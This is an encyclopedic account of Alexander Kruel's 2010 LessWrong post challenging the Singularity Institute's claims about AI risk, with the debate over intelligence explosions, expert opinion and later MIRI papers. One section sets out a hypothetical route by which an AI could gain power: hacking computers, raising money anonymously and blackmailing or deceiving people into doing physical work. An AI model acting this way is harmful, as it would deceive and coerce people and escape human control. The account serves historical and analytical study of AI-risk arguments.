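# "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?": XiXiDu's 2010 challenge to the Singularity Institute and the replies

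## The post, its author and the institute in 2010

*Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* is an essay that Alexander Kruel, a German reader of the online forum LessWrong, posted there in August 2010 under the username XiXiDu. "SIAI" stands for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity which warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity and asked the public for money to help prevent it. XiXiDu, himself a donor, asked whether the institute had evidence for its warnings or only arguments that agreed with one another, why better-known experts did not share its alarm, and whether someone in his position should give it money. The essay received more than 600 comments, some from people who worked at the institute. SIAI changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

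### SIAI and its ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started SIAI in 2000. In 2010 the institute predicted on its website that humanity would probably create a powerful AI in the coming decades. Its stated objectives were to ensure that friendly AI was developed, to prevent unsafe AI from causing harm, and to encourage rational thought about humanity's future. It regarded AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

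SIAI was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that did not yet exist and would be able to do the range of intellectual work that humans can. That work includes designing AI, so an AGI could design a better version of itself. The new version would be better at designing AI too, and the process might continue until the result was far more capable than any human. People at SIAI called this an intelligence explosion, and LessWrong users usually called it "FOOM".

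Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a system that makes plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. The forum's stock example of an unfriendly AI was a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. It would not need to hate people to use them up along with everything else, because its goal gave it no reason to spare them. A commenter called ata, who hoped to do this kind of research, divided the work into defining the machine's goal precisely enough to program it and proving that the machine would keep that goal while it rewrote its own code. SIAI was not trying to build an AGI in the meantime. "We need understanding, not robots," the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote. According to ata, Yudkowsky had spent a year on AI theory with a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, but the content of that research was not public.

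SIAI was small. Another commenter, NihilCredo, put its yearly budget at about $500,000. A supporter called Rain reported paying more than 3 percent of that year's operating costs from an upper-middle-class income, which would be at least $15,000 by NihilCredo's estimate. These figures come from commenters and are unaudited, but SIAI's position paper also described the institute as too small to do all the research it wanted. The charity evaluator GiveWell talked to SIAI some months later, and the notes by GiveWell (2011) mention a fellows program about to end, a "Rationality Bootcamp" planned for the summer, and some research on decision theory and on ways to augment intelligence.

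Outsiders tended to treat SIAI and Yudkowsky as the same thing, as XiXiDu did. Yudkowsky corrected him: "Michael Vassar is leading. I'm writing a book." Vassar was the institute's president. Yudkowsky, a research fellow and the institute's best-known theorist, decided questions such as the form of an AI's goal system, but not whom to hire. When XiXiDu asked for the institute's proofs, Yudkowsky had put aside research on Friendly AI, its central problem. After the book he planned to study mathematics for a year and then return to that research, "hopefully forever".

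The book was to be about rationality, and it drew on what Yudkowsky had already written online. LessWrong had grown out of *Overcoming Bias*, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. His contribution, known as the Sequences, was several hundred linked essays on cognitive bias, probability, quantum physics, ethics and AI. One commenter described SIAI's program as the conclusion of a chain of reasoning and the Sequences as most of the chain. The Sequences were therefore the standard answer to critics, though they were demanding to read. A long-time reader complained in the thread that the essays constantly link to others that the reader should already know.

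### XiXiDu and the deleted post

XiXiDu said he had failed secondary school. He had grown up in a family of Jehovah's Witnesses, which he said had taught him how to sell people strange ideas. He sent people links to Yudkowsky's essays almost every day, and his homepage had listed SIAI among his favorite sites for years. He accepted that AI was one existential risk among several. He went on to publish much more criticism of the institute, and later tried to make peace with it in *Breaking the vicious cycle*.

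XiXiDu admitted in the comments that he had never read up on SIAI's program and had spent no more than ten minutes on the post, pasting it together from earlier comments. He also said that SIAI was "just a punching bag" and that something else had provoked him.

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but had not helped to create it. According to XiXiDu, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot in bold capitals and then removed the post. XiXiDu heard that the idea had given some readers nightmares, including people working for SIAI. He wanted to find out whether there was good reason for such fear without drawing attention back to the deleted post.

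### Two versions of the question

The text that stands on LessWrong today is not quite the one that people answered. XiXiDu revised it on January 6, 2011, and in a note at the end he called the result slightly improved, with the same conclusions. The original had gone up by August 17, 2010, when other LessWrong posts were already linking to it. Much of it survives in the passages that commenters quoted. It had a summary line asking whether SIAI was "evidence-based or merely following a certain philosophy", and it had a list of claims that XiXiDu said he lacked the education to judge. They included:

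- that runaway superhuman AI is possible;
- that such an AI could use advanced nanotechnology, of the "grey goo" kind that copies itself without limit, to do great damage;
- that progress would be exponential and not a slow development over many centuries;
- that it is worth spending most of one's resources on a future whose likelihood he could not estimate;
- that Yudkowsky and SIAI are the right and only ones to lead the work.

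XiXiDu wrote that he could not judge these claims, so it seemed unreasonable "to put all my eggs in one basket". In the original post, he also mentioned that he was a donor and named the science-fiction novelist Charles Stross among the people who ought to have been worried.

The revised text omits all of this, along with the phrase "exponential evolving superhuman AI", which Yudkowsky had attacked on the ground that SIAI believed in neither the exponential nor the evolution. The cuts made the essay tidier but the thread harder to follow. A new reader cannot see what prompted Yudkowsky's scorn for XiXiDu's "favorite SF writers", or tell that XiXiDu had disclosed his donations from the start.

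The revision kept the core of the argument. In the 2011 wording, XiXiDu wrote that SIAI's estimates propped one another up, like what Germans call "a castle in the air". He saw no peer review or third-party examination. He argued that anyone who builds a movement on the likelihood of superhuman AI must offer "other kinds of evidence" than consistency. He compared the case to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which he thought may be the only consistent reading of the physics and still be a poor basis for further speculation.

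He then asked why Yudkowsky seemed to be the only semi-popular person warning of the danger. Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky all knew about the idea of superhuman AI, yet none of them was fully committed to supporting SIAI. Educated people outside the forum had told him that too many questions were open to justify neglecting nearer dangers. Meanwhile, supporters were giving SIAI considerable sums.

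The rest of the post depends on the complaint about evidence. A reader who could check SIAI's reasoning would have little need to count which famous people believed it. XiXiDu could not check it, so he relied on the behavior of people who perhaps could. Because SIAI was asking for money, he could not simply leave the matter undecided.

### The exchange

Yudkowsky began by asking whether XiXiDu had read the Sequence on quantum mechanics. If XiXiDu had read it and still could not see that many-worlds was obviously true, then in Yudkowsky's view he was really asking what a person without "sufficient g-factor", or general intelligence, should believe about SIAI. Yudkowsky added that XiXiDu's smart friends were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong". One commenter who had found the many-worlds essays convincing still objected to treating reserved judgment as a lack of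 intelligence. Another called the remark rude. When the user multifoliaterose complained that Yudkowsky kept picking at the weak parts of the post, Yudkowsky replied that the post was a handful of small "huh?"s and asked for a single point to answer.

Many readers agreed with XiXiDu that the post was flawed. Aleksei Riikonen, who had admired SIAI for years, said that XiXiDu had attributed positions to the institute that it did not hold, such as the idea that only Yudkowsky should lead. Another commenter asked whether there was more to the post than a refusal to read the Sequences. One reader downvoted the post for its reasoning, then donated to SIAI because the discussion had been so useful.

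Others thought the question overdue. One suspected that many members had similar doubts but kept quiet for fear of ridicule, and that the tone of the replies was justifying that fear. HughRistik argued that an organization that asks for money must justify itself at several levels of detail, even if it has to repeat itself "a lot". That argument holds however badly XiXiDu wrote. It also answers the charge that he had not done the reading, since most potential donors will not have done it either.

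The votes provoked the harshest remark. A user called Furcas said he had voted the post up only to get Yudkowsky to reply, and did not think it was any good. Yudkowsky answered that Furcas should have written a better version himself. Yudkowsky added that he had learned to classify people like XiXiDu as "noisemakers" who absorb attention and never start "pitching in". XiXiDu asked what would count as pitching in, since he was donating to SIAI and promoting it all over the web.

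Yudkowsky apologized, writing that his "perceptual system" had completely misclassified XiXiDu and that he would take this as a concrete reason to doubt it in future. He added that it was really important to tell him about donations in a post like this one, because criticism from someone who helps gets far more consideration than criticism from someone looking for an excuse not to help. The user xamdam pointed out that XiXiDu had already mentioned the donations in the post.

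The commenter cata defended the principle, arguing that a proven supporter's criticism is more likely to be sincere and so deserves more credit. That may be a reasonable way to ration a busy person's time. But XiXiDu's questions were the same before and after Yudkowsky learned about the donations, and a stranger who asked them without donating would apparently have remained a noisemaker to him.

The apology led to the fullest answer that anyone from SIAI gave in the thread. Because Yudkowsky was preparing for the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, he answered the original post quickly, line by line, and asked others to supply the links. He referred XiXiDu to his long debate with Hanson on the intelligence explosion for the danger of runaway AI, and to *Nanosystems*, a technical book by the engineer Eric Drexler, for nanotechnology. He advised starting with a recurring payment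 "that doesn't hurt" and thinking about giving more later.

Vassar and Carl Shulman, who also worked for SIAI, replied too. Vassar was brisk, and told XiXiDu that he could not see where his beliefs about AI might come from. Shulman was more accommodating and agreed that concise, complete and accessible accounts of the case did not exist. Most of the other replies came from people with no authority to speak for the institute. Rain said so at the start of a long list of reasons for donating. Kaj Sotala and a user called orthonormal gave their own answers to parts of XiXiDu's list. So although XiXiDu had asked about SIAI's reasoning, much of what he got was its supporters' reconstruction of it.

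XiXiDu told Yudkowsky that he had never come across the debate with Hanson. He had donated to SIAI and publicized it without knowing about the main text that Yudkowsky, its leading thinker, now offered in support of its main claim. He was glad to have the reference, but he wrote back that it was not what he had asked for: "Where are the formulas? What are the variables?"

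## The demand for evidence and the institute's answer

XiXiDu asked for formulas and variables because he thought SIAI was relying on argument where it needed observation. He argued that a set of claims can be consistent and still be fiction, because people can imagine any number of consistent worlds and can learn which one they live in only by observation. He accepted that superhuman AI was "a valid speculation", but thought that further argument could not make it more than that.

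XiXiDu best illustrated his demand for evidence in the comments to *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*. If someone announced that a particle collider would destroy the world with a probability of 75 percent, he would ask where the number came from and what experts with no connection to the person thought of it. He would not accept "I have a bunch of good arguments" or "do you have better data than me?" as a reply. The second was aimed at Yudkowsky, who had just asked whether XiXiDu had better data from somewhere else and had added that suspending judgment was not a realistic policy.

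It is reasonable to ask where a number comes from. Physicists can answer that question for the collider by applying a well-tested theory, but in 2010 nobody had a comparable theory of machine intelligence, so nobody could have met the same demand, whether or not the danger was real. The commenter wedrifid added that no sane person would run the decisive experiment, so evidence had to include careful reasoning from known physics. Yudkowsky described SIAI's method as "complex multi-step extrapolations" from generalizations supported by evidence, and said nobody could expect experimental confirmation of the final step.

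XiXiDu asked how SIAI's claims differed from fiction. He also asked what SIAI expected to see if explosive self-improvement was possible, and what data could surprise it. The last two questions were better than the one about formulas, because SIAI could have answered them without a finished theory.

### A chain or a web

One commenter put the complaint in terms of probability. If SIAI's conclusion depended on many steps of reasoning, the commenter asked, was each step certain enough to make the whole argument nearly certain? Ten independent steps that are each 90 percent likely to be true, for example, have about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of all being true. A reader could therefore find every step convincing and still have good reason to think the conclusion is probably wrong.

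The same commenter suggested that Yudkowsky could reply that the reasoning formed a web and could survive the loss of some strands. Additional arguments would then make the conclusion more likely, not less. If three independent routes lead to a conclusion and each has a 30 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

Both results hold only if the events are independent. Suppose the three routes share a premise that is 50 percent likely, and each works 60 percent of the time if the premise is true. Each route still has a 30 percent chance, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 47 percent. Dependence also matters in chains of events. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen writes the case as p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B), where A is human-level AI within 100 years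 and each later event can happen only if the one before it does. Because the later terms are conditional, someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive can still think that much smarter machines would soon follow it. Nielsen gives a range for each term, for a hypothetical skeptic and a hypothetical enthusiast, which is close to what XiXiDu wanted from SIAI.

Critics generally saw the institute's argument as a chain of uncertain steps. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and adviser to SIAI, reconstructed it this way in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his account, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably improve itself very fast. It will then probably become one of the many kinds of superhuman mind that do not fit human values well enough to keep people happy or alive. Goertzel wrote that the reasoning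 made sense if one accepted the premises, then added, "But, I don't." XiXiDu later made the same objection in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, where he called the case "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many things have to be true at once.

Yudkowsky said that the intelligence explosion was the conclusion of many "disjunctive" lines of reasoning, any of which might be enough. Nesov argued that the case did not depend on AI arriving soon or improving quickly, because a future that nobody had deliberately made Friendly would drift away from human values even if it took a thousand years.

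The case seems to require three things, each of which could happen in several ways: someone builds an AGI, it becomes too powerful for people to correct, and its goals conflict with theirs. Kaj Sotala mentioned that an AGI could be built by working out the brain's design and copying it, or by simulating a whole human brain, which the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom thought might be technically possible by about 2030 to 2050. But having more ways to build an AGI doesn't show that its goals would be bad. Neither side persuaded the other partly because supporters focused on how many ways each step could happen, while critics focused on how many steps the case required.

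### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky answered the question about chains by saying that the positive arguments were short. He said most of SIAI's key claims were antipredictions, which sound bold only because people start with an unjustified expectation of something narrower. "Fast AI" meant that few possible artificial minds would run at human speed. The slow ones that never sped up would not matter much, and the fast ones were the worry. "UnFriendly AI" meant that most possible minds do not share human values and that most intuitive methods of building one that does will fail. The long arguments served to correct people's mistakes, which could be of any number.

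Yudkowsky made a partial exception for self-improvement, where the argument did approach complexity. An AI that improves its own ability to make improvements sets off many interacting effects, and he thought these were unlikely to add up to steady exponential growth at a rate that humans could comfortably follow. He kept referring XiXiDu to his debate with Hanson on this subject, a long series of blog posts that began in November 2008 with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?", about a company that improves its own tools. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected growth from AI to join smoothly with growth in the world economy. Yudkowsky advised XiXiDu to imagine one world in which people build AIs that do not take off and another in which the AIs do, and to ask which made more sense. He thought that people who looked at only one of them would just notice how much they doubted it.

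In the comments on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, rwallace replied that these claims were antipredictions only relative to science-fiction robots, the "metal men" who think at human speed and have human motives. From any other starting point, they were ordinary predictions that needed ordinary support. He also thought that most possible artificial minds would be neither Friendly nor unfriendly.

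This objection is serious because an antiprediction spreads probability over a range of possibilities that someone has to choose. Minds that care about humans are a tiny fraction of all the minds that could exist, but they might be a much larger fraction of the programs that people would want to build and keep running. Another commenter argued that only the minds we might actually build matter, and that they will be "far from random".

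The user whpearson answered with an often-repeated story from machine learning, in which a neural network meant to distinguish two kinds of tank learned instead to tell what time of day the photographs were taken. The story is a good reason to doubt that designers will get what they intend, but as the other commenter said, it does not show that the result will be catastrophic.

XiXiDu had noticed a related problem. He asked how an antiprediction could do more than weaken the prediction it attacks if it is no better informed than that prediction. Having no reason to expect AI to stop near human level justifies a wider range of guesses, but SIAI needed more than that to be confident that AI would go far beyond human level.

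### Limits on self-improvement

The other half of rwallace's objection was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a job. If a fraction p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose an AI does 90 percent of a research project instantly and people do the remaining 10 percent at their old pace. The project goes ten times faster, and making the AI faster won't help until it can take over some of the human part.

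The commenter soreff raised the possibility of diminishing returns, where more effort eventually stops improving a solution by much. His toy example was breaking records by making random attempts. The expected number of records in n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows logarithmically, so a thousand attempts yield about seven records and a million only about fourteen. If parts of intelligence are like this, a machine with vastly more resources than a human might do only slightly better.

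He also gave a real example, the optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into faster machine code and can be run on itself. The resulting faster compiler can use the time it saves to look for more improvements. Such a compiler literally improves itself, but no explosion follows. The user gwern replied that a compiler has to produce code that does exactly what the original did, which puts a hard limit on the gains. An AI redesigning itself could switch to a different method, so the example is weak evidence, as soreff had said. It does show that self-improvement alone is not enough for an explosion, because each round also has to make the next one sufficiently easier.

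Gwern offered XiXiDu some outside evidence that machines could far surpass humans. Algorithms had found patterns in Netflix's film ratings that made no sense to people, and an evolutionary program had designed a circuit that worked for reasons its makers could not follow. In chess, the engine Rybka had a rating of 3265, against 2851 for Garry Kasparov at his peak and about 2500 for a new grandmaster. XiXiDu said that gwern had come much closer than anyone else to what he was asking for, but thought chess was too far from the kind of ability that could threaten humanity.

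A user called Aron2 thought the chess example supported the opposite conclusion. He wrote that humans could still beat the best programs if the program started a pawn down, and that the handicap humans needed might never reach two pawns. He suggested that people might always keep the equivalent of a one-pawn advantage over AI through their control of the economy and the law. Gwern turned the chess claim into a testable prediction that no grandmaster would lose a match to a computer at two-pawn odds by 2050.

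Chess engines have since passed that mark, at least in fast games. The open-source engine Leela Chess Zero has beaten grandmasters at blitz after starting without a knight, which players usually value at about three pawns. A slow match at two-pawn odds would be a fairer test of gwern's wording, but Aron2's "ever" already looks much too strong. Shulman raised a different doubt, about whether humans would keep the advantage that the pawn represented. He pointed out that countries that restricted their AI would lose ground to those that did not, and that governments often fail to hold on to power even against other people.

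### Danger without nanotechnology

XiXiDu could not see how an AI confined to a computer could threaten anyone unless advanced nanotechnology already existed. One reply was that a superhuman AI could invent it. XiXiDu tried to write out how this might go. The AI solves the scientific problems and secretly mails the answers to a researcher, who founds a company. The AI then buys the company's shares and installs a front man. By that point, he said, the story relied on one shaky assumption after another, which was what he had been complaining about.

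Shulman's answer did not depend on nanotechnology. Human criminals already made money anonymously online and controlled millions of hacked computers, and an AI could do the same and rent more computing power with the proceeds. It could pay, blackmail or deceive people into doing physical work, and use their phones to see and give directions. Over time, it would have more robots and automated vehicles to use. Shulman warned that the details of any particular scenario would make it look contrived, but said that this was the result of asking for one. This part of the case is disjunctive, since an AI would need only one of these methods to work.

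XiXiDu replied that he knew these arguments and that they were among his reasons for donating, but he thought the worst case would be about as bad as a local nuclear war. He believed an artificial mind would be too alien to gather power unnoticed, and would not try to improve itself without limit unless its makers had given it that aim. On self-improvement, the commenter timtyler referred him to *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argues that a system with almost any open-ended goal will tend to improve itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. This argument about how goals work gave XiXiDu more to examine than a claim about the range of possible minds.

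### What SIAI published afterwards

Shulman had conceded that the case lacked a concise and accessible statement. XiXiDu told gwern that such a statement should contain the main propositions, the conclusions and probabilities that SIAI drew from them, and references to work by people outside the institute. On November 1, 2010, three days after Goertzel's essay, he returned to the subject in a post called *What I would like the SIAI to publish*.

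Yudkowsky had been discouraging about peer review, writing that scientists had no reason to read very long arguments by outsiders because they would gain no prestige from it. *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* argued instead that the institute would benefit from writing for those journals, and gave advice on how to do it. Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director, also accepted much of the criticism. After reviewing a draft of Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing".

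Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon supplied some of that writing in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2013). The paper gives separate reasons to expect human-level AI this century, an intelligence explosion after it, and very bad results if nobody controls the explosion. Readers could now see each step of the argument and decide which to doubt. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also from 2013, now appears in the same volume as the debate with Hanson. It examines what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, a question soreff had raised with the compiler example.

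These papers met XiXiDu's request for a clear statement much better than his request for data. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series that recommends Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper as core reading, acknowledges the reason, which is that nobody can try several intelligence explosions and see which works best.

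## Why other experts were not alarmed

XiXiDu did not trust himself to judge SIAI's arguments, so he looked at what better-informed people were doing. Vinge had been writing about superhuman AI for decades, Kurzweil had made the idea famous, and Hanson had debated it with Yudkowsky. Minsky, Drexler and Gary Drescher, a computer scientist who wrote about rational choice, also knew the subject. XiXiDu asked why, if the danger was real, these people were not "running amok" to warn everyone, or at least giving all they had to SIAI. He said he could have picked other names, because he was troubled that it seemed to be everyone against Yudkowsky and a few unknown followers.

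### When silence is evidence

Experts' silence is evidence against a danger only if they would be more likely to speak up if the danger were real. Suppose an expert has a 90 percent chance of staying quiet if there is no danger and a 60 percent chance if there is. Someone who starts with a 50 percent probability of danger should lower it to 40 percent after meeting one quiet expert. Six quiet experts would lower it to about 8 percent, but only if they had made up their minds independently. If they were all quiet for the same reason, such as embarrassment about the subject, the other five would add very little evidence.

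Several of the people XiXiDu named had discussed the dangers of AI. A commenter quoted Vinge's essay on the singularity, which lists the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results. Minsky had suggested that a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, might seize the Earth's resources to build more computers. Kurzweil had co-founded the Singularity Summit with SIAI. According to Shulman, Kurzweil thought that no way of making AI friendly was foolproof, but that AI would probably be well integrated with human society.

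None of these experts had given SIAI everything they had, but believing in the danger would not have been enough reason to do so. They would also have had to believe that SIAI could reduce the danger and that their money and time had no better use.

Charles Stross may have been quiet for a different reason. The commenter whpearson thought Stross was so pessimistic about controlling a runaway AI that he saw no point in worrying about it, and Shulman agreed. XiXiDu also remembered an interview in which another novelist, Greg Egan, explained why he was not worried. Egan believed that humans had crossed a threshold in abstract reasoning that put them on an equal footing with any other reasoner, much as any general-purpose computer can in principle run any program. Vassar replied that Egan should try telling that to the Aztecs.

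The philosopher David Chalmers was the best example of hidden concern. One commenter reported that Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at "somewhat more than one-half" and thought an intelligence explosion would quite likely follow. He had not said so publicly until he was invited to the 2009 Singularity Summit, and he described a stigma left by science fiction and AI's early failures. The same commenter said that AI researchers also feared provoking a public backlash like the one against genetically engineered crops. XiXiDu accepted this as evidence from an outsider, but said he could not learn from it how anyone had arrived at their estimates.

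### The many-worlds test

Yudkowsky's main explanation was that good reasoning is rare and a single mistake can ruin it. He wrote that people who teach sound methods very often fail to use them. He also mentioned pluralistic ignorance, in which people stay calm because everyone around them looks calm. In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

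This is a good reason not to take much comfort from calm bystanders. But bystanders are just as calm when there is no fire, so the effect weakens XiXiDu's evidence without adding any for SIAI. It is also a poor explanation for Hanson's lack of alarm, since he had spent weeks debating the supposed danger with the man who was warning about it.

XiXiDu still needed some way to tell whether Yudkowsky reasoned better than the experts. Yudkowsky pointed him to the essays on the many-worlds interpretation. He thought they argued for it so clearly that a reader could see it was right, even though many physicists disagreed. A reader who saw that he was right and the experts were wrong about quantum mechanics would have a reason to trust him over the experts on AI. This was the background to his remark about "g-factor".

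The best objection came from a commenter who found the arguments for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, fairly convincing because they fitted what he knew of biology. He did not know enough physics to judge the arguments for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics in the same way, so Yudkowsky could argue for it "with completely made-up claims, and I'd have no way to tell". XiXiDu called this probably the best comment so far.

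A later critic found a mistake near the start of the quantum essays, in the phases of the light waves. Mitchell Porter, a commenter who knew the physics, agreed that a factor was wrong but hoped people would judge the essays on their main argument. The mistake may not matter much to that argument, but few of the test's intended readers could have found it or known whether it mattered.

The commenter who called the g-factor remark rude also denied that intelligence was the deciding factor. He had recently met someone with very high test scores who knew the arguments and still preferred physicist David Bohm's rival theory, in which particles always have definite positions. The essays did not convince another reader, jimrandomh, who gave many-worlds a probability of only 80 percent after working on a related puzzle himself.

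When a commenter called Unknowns asked whether Hanson would be stupid too if he was not convinced, Yudkowsky said it "would start to become a serious possibility". Unknowns thought he remembered Hanson giving about a 30 percent chance that many-worlds was false. Yudkowsky suspected Hanson was being "conveniently modest".

Many-worlds also had problems as a test of someone's judgment. One reader cited an FAQ saying that most cosmologists and quantum field theorists already accepted it. If that was true, agreeing with them was no sign of unusual judgment. If most physicists rejected it, readers still faced XiXiDu's original problem, which was that one persuasive writer disagreed with most of the experts. Even being completely right about quantum mechanics would be little evidence that someone could forecast a technology that does not exist yet.

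The commenter rwallace told Yudkowsky that he would lose an argument from authority. He said that Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, had "vastly more impressive" credentials and thought AGI work should wait for at least another couple of decades of progress. Shulman asked for the source, which rwallace did not have to hand, and said that the view was not unusually pessimistic. Norvig's reported view concerned when to try building AGI and did not address whether AGI would be safe. Norvig and Stuart Russell's textbook, the standard one in the field, already discussed the risk and cited Yudkowsky on Friendly AI.

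### The founder and the odds

According to orthonormal, Yudkowsky stood out because of a selection effect. The first smart, motivated and charismatic person to reach SIAI's conclusions would probably start something like SIAI, so it was no surprise that such a person ran it. XiXiDu replied that Yudkowsky was not the first smart person to reach those conclusions and was not charismatic. The selection effect explains why the most worried person leads the institute, but not why other people who knew about it had not joined or donated.

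The commenter Unknowns said that Hanson gave about a 1 percent chance that an AI would "foom" and destroy the world, and that he thought this high enough to justify precautions. Shulman explained that the 1 percent covered only one scenario, in which a very small group builds an AI that grows from a millionth of the world economy or less to far more than the rest of it. The estimate did not cover war over AI, mistakes by governments and large companies, or competition among AIs that destroys what people value.

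Hanson gave Shulman a range of 1 to 50 percent for all AI causes together, meaning that he expected his estimate to fall there once he had thought about it more. About 80 percent of the AI he had in mind was brain emulation, or detailed computer copies of human brains, which he expected before any other human-level AI. He also expected large organizations to build AI, its abilities to grow fairly slowly, and safety measures to keep it under control in most cases. Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how AI would arrive, but he did not think the danger was negligible.

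Another commenter posted a survey from a conference on global catastrophic risks held by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center led by Bostrom. The median estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percent from AI. Timtyler objected that people who attend such a conference already think the risks are important. Rain suggested that their estimates might be higher because they knew more. Shulman pointed out that most of them studied other dangers, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons, and still attributed more than a quarter of the total to AI. He added that asking about risks one by one tends to raise the estimates.

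The survey had no question on how likely AGI was by 2100, so nobody could work out how dangerous the participants thought AGI would be if it was built. If the chance of AGI by 2100 was roughly even, as Chalmers estimated, a 5 percent overall risk would mean a risk of about 10 percent if AGI was built.

### XiXiDu writes to the experts

While the thread was still active, XiXiDu started writing to the kind of people he had named. In the first reply he quoted, an unnamed person called SIAI a cult based on the "haphazard musings of a high school dropout". XiXiDu later added a warning that the reply contained falsehoods about Yudkowsky.

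In 2011 XiXiDu began questioning researchers more systematically, sending them a standard set of questions and publishing their answers on LessWrong. He asked by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level AI, how likely it was to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level within hours, days or five years, and how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. *Interview Series on Risks from AI* lists 36 people who answered. Most worked on AI, but the list also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. Minsky, the first person XiXiDu wrote to, never replied. The list does not give the number of people who ignored him, so it is not a representative survey.

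Three of the researchers gave figures for both the date and the danger:

| Respondent | 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI | Human extinction from badly made AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2018, 2028, 2050 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01% this century |
| Michael Littman | 2050, 2062, 2112 | "epsilon" (a negligibly small number) |

Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He had some connection to SIAI, whose Canadian branch had awarded him a $10,000 prize. His extinction figure covered the period within about a year of human-level AI, and he added that he did not think anyone had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease.

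But Legg did not accept all of SIAI's program. He doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe before knowing how it would work. He also expected that the people who built a human-level AI would make it superhuman, and that it would start improving itself only after that. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but feared that large companies and governments might begin a secret arms race once they took it seriously.

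The view of Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, is harder for SIAI to explain. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*, he redefined human-level AI as AI that could do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave a 90 percent chance that it would reach superhuman intelligence within five years, but only a 0.01 percent chance of extinction. Commenters found this combination strange. He had read some of Omohundro's work on the motives of machines and recommended it to XiXiDu, so he knew something about the subject. He seems to have thought that a fast takeoff was likely but would probably not be fatal.

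Other experts were responding to claims SIAI had not made. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than a self-aware AI, and that the real danger was AI so stupid that it killed people by accident. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, William Uther similarly expected problems like those of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water, rather than those in the *Terminator* films. A commenter pointed out that the apprentice's problem was the one LessWrong was worried about. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman complained that people asked about Skynet, the villain of the *Terminator* films, after every robot demonstration, and that the question ended all useful discussion.

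David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina said he had long been surprised that people were not more concerned. He was not worried yet himself, because AI's problems looked so difficult that AI seemed far away.

Some LessWrong readers thought the letters were doing harm. Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, warned XiXiDu that the questions would make him "seem uninformed" and might make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments. Others said that the term "human-level" made people think of humanlike robots, and XiXiDu later replaced it with a list of abilities such as science and programming. The respondents also had complaints. One concluded, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," after reading the comments on his answers.

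XiXiDu also asked John Baez, a mathematical physicist who had interviewed Yudkowsky on his blog, to review SIAI's arguments. Baez said he had read most of the material and had been interested in the singularity since about 1980. XiXiDu concluded that either the case was weak or a world-class mathematician had failed to understand it. But Baez had already suggested another explanation, that groups of intelligent people disagree about which threats matter most and do not talk to one another enough. He could also have found the case fairly strong and still preferred to work on the environment.

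In a dispute with Egan at about the same time, Yudkowsky said he thought the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity was easily above 10 percent. If someone could show that it was below 1 percent, he would put AI aside and work on other neglected dangers. Both of Legg's figures were above 1 percent and Nilsson's was far below it, so the choice of expert could decide which side of that threshold the risk fell on.

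### What the experts think now

XiXiDu's question would be hard to ask in the same form today. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Legg, Norvig and Chalmers signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main inventors of modern machine learning. In 2010 timtyler had mentioned the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as someone who thought these problems were far away. In 2023 Hofstadter said that recent progress had shaken his deepest beliefs and frightened him.

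Others on XiXiDu's list never adopted SIAI's view. Hanson still rejects the idea that one system will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could be many specialized services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Kurzweil remains an optimist. Minsky died in 2016 and Vinge in 2024.

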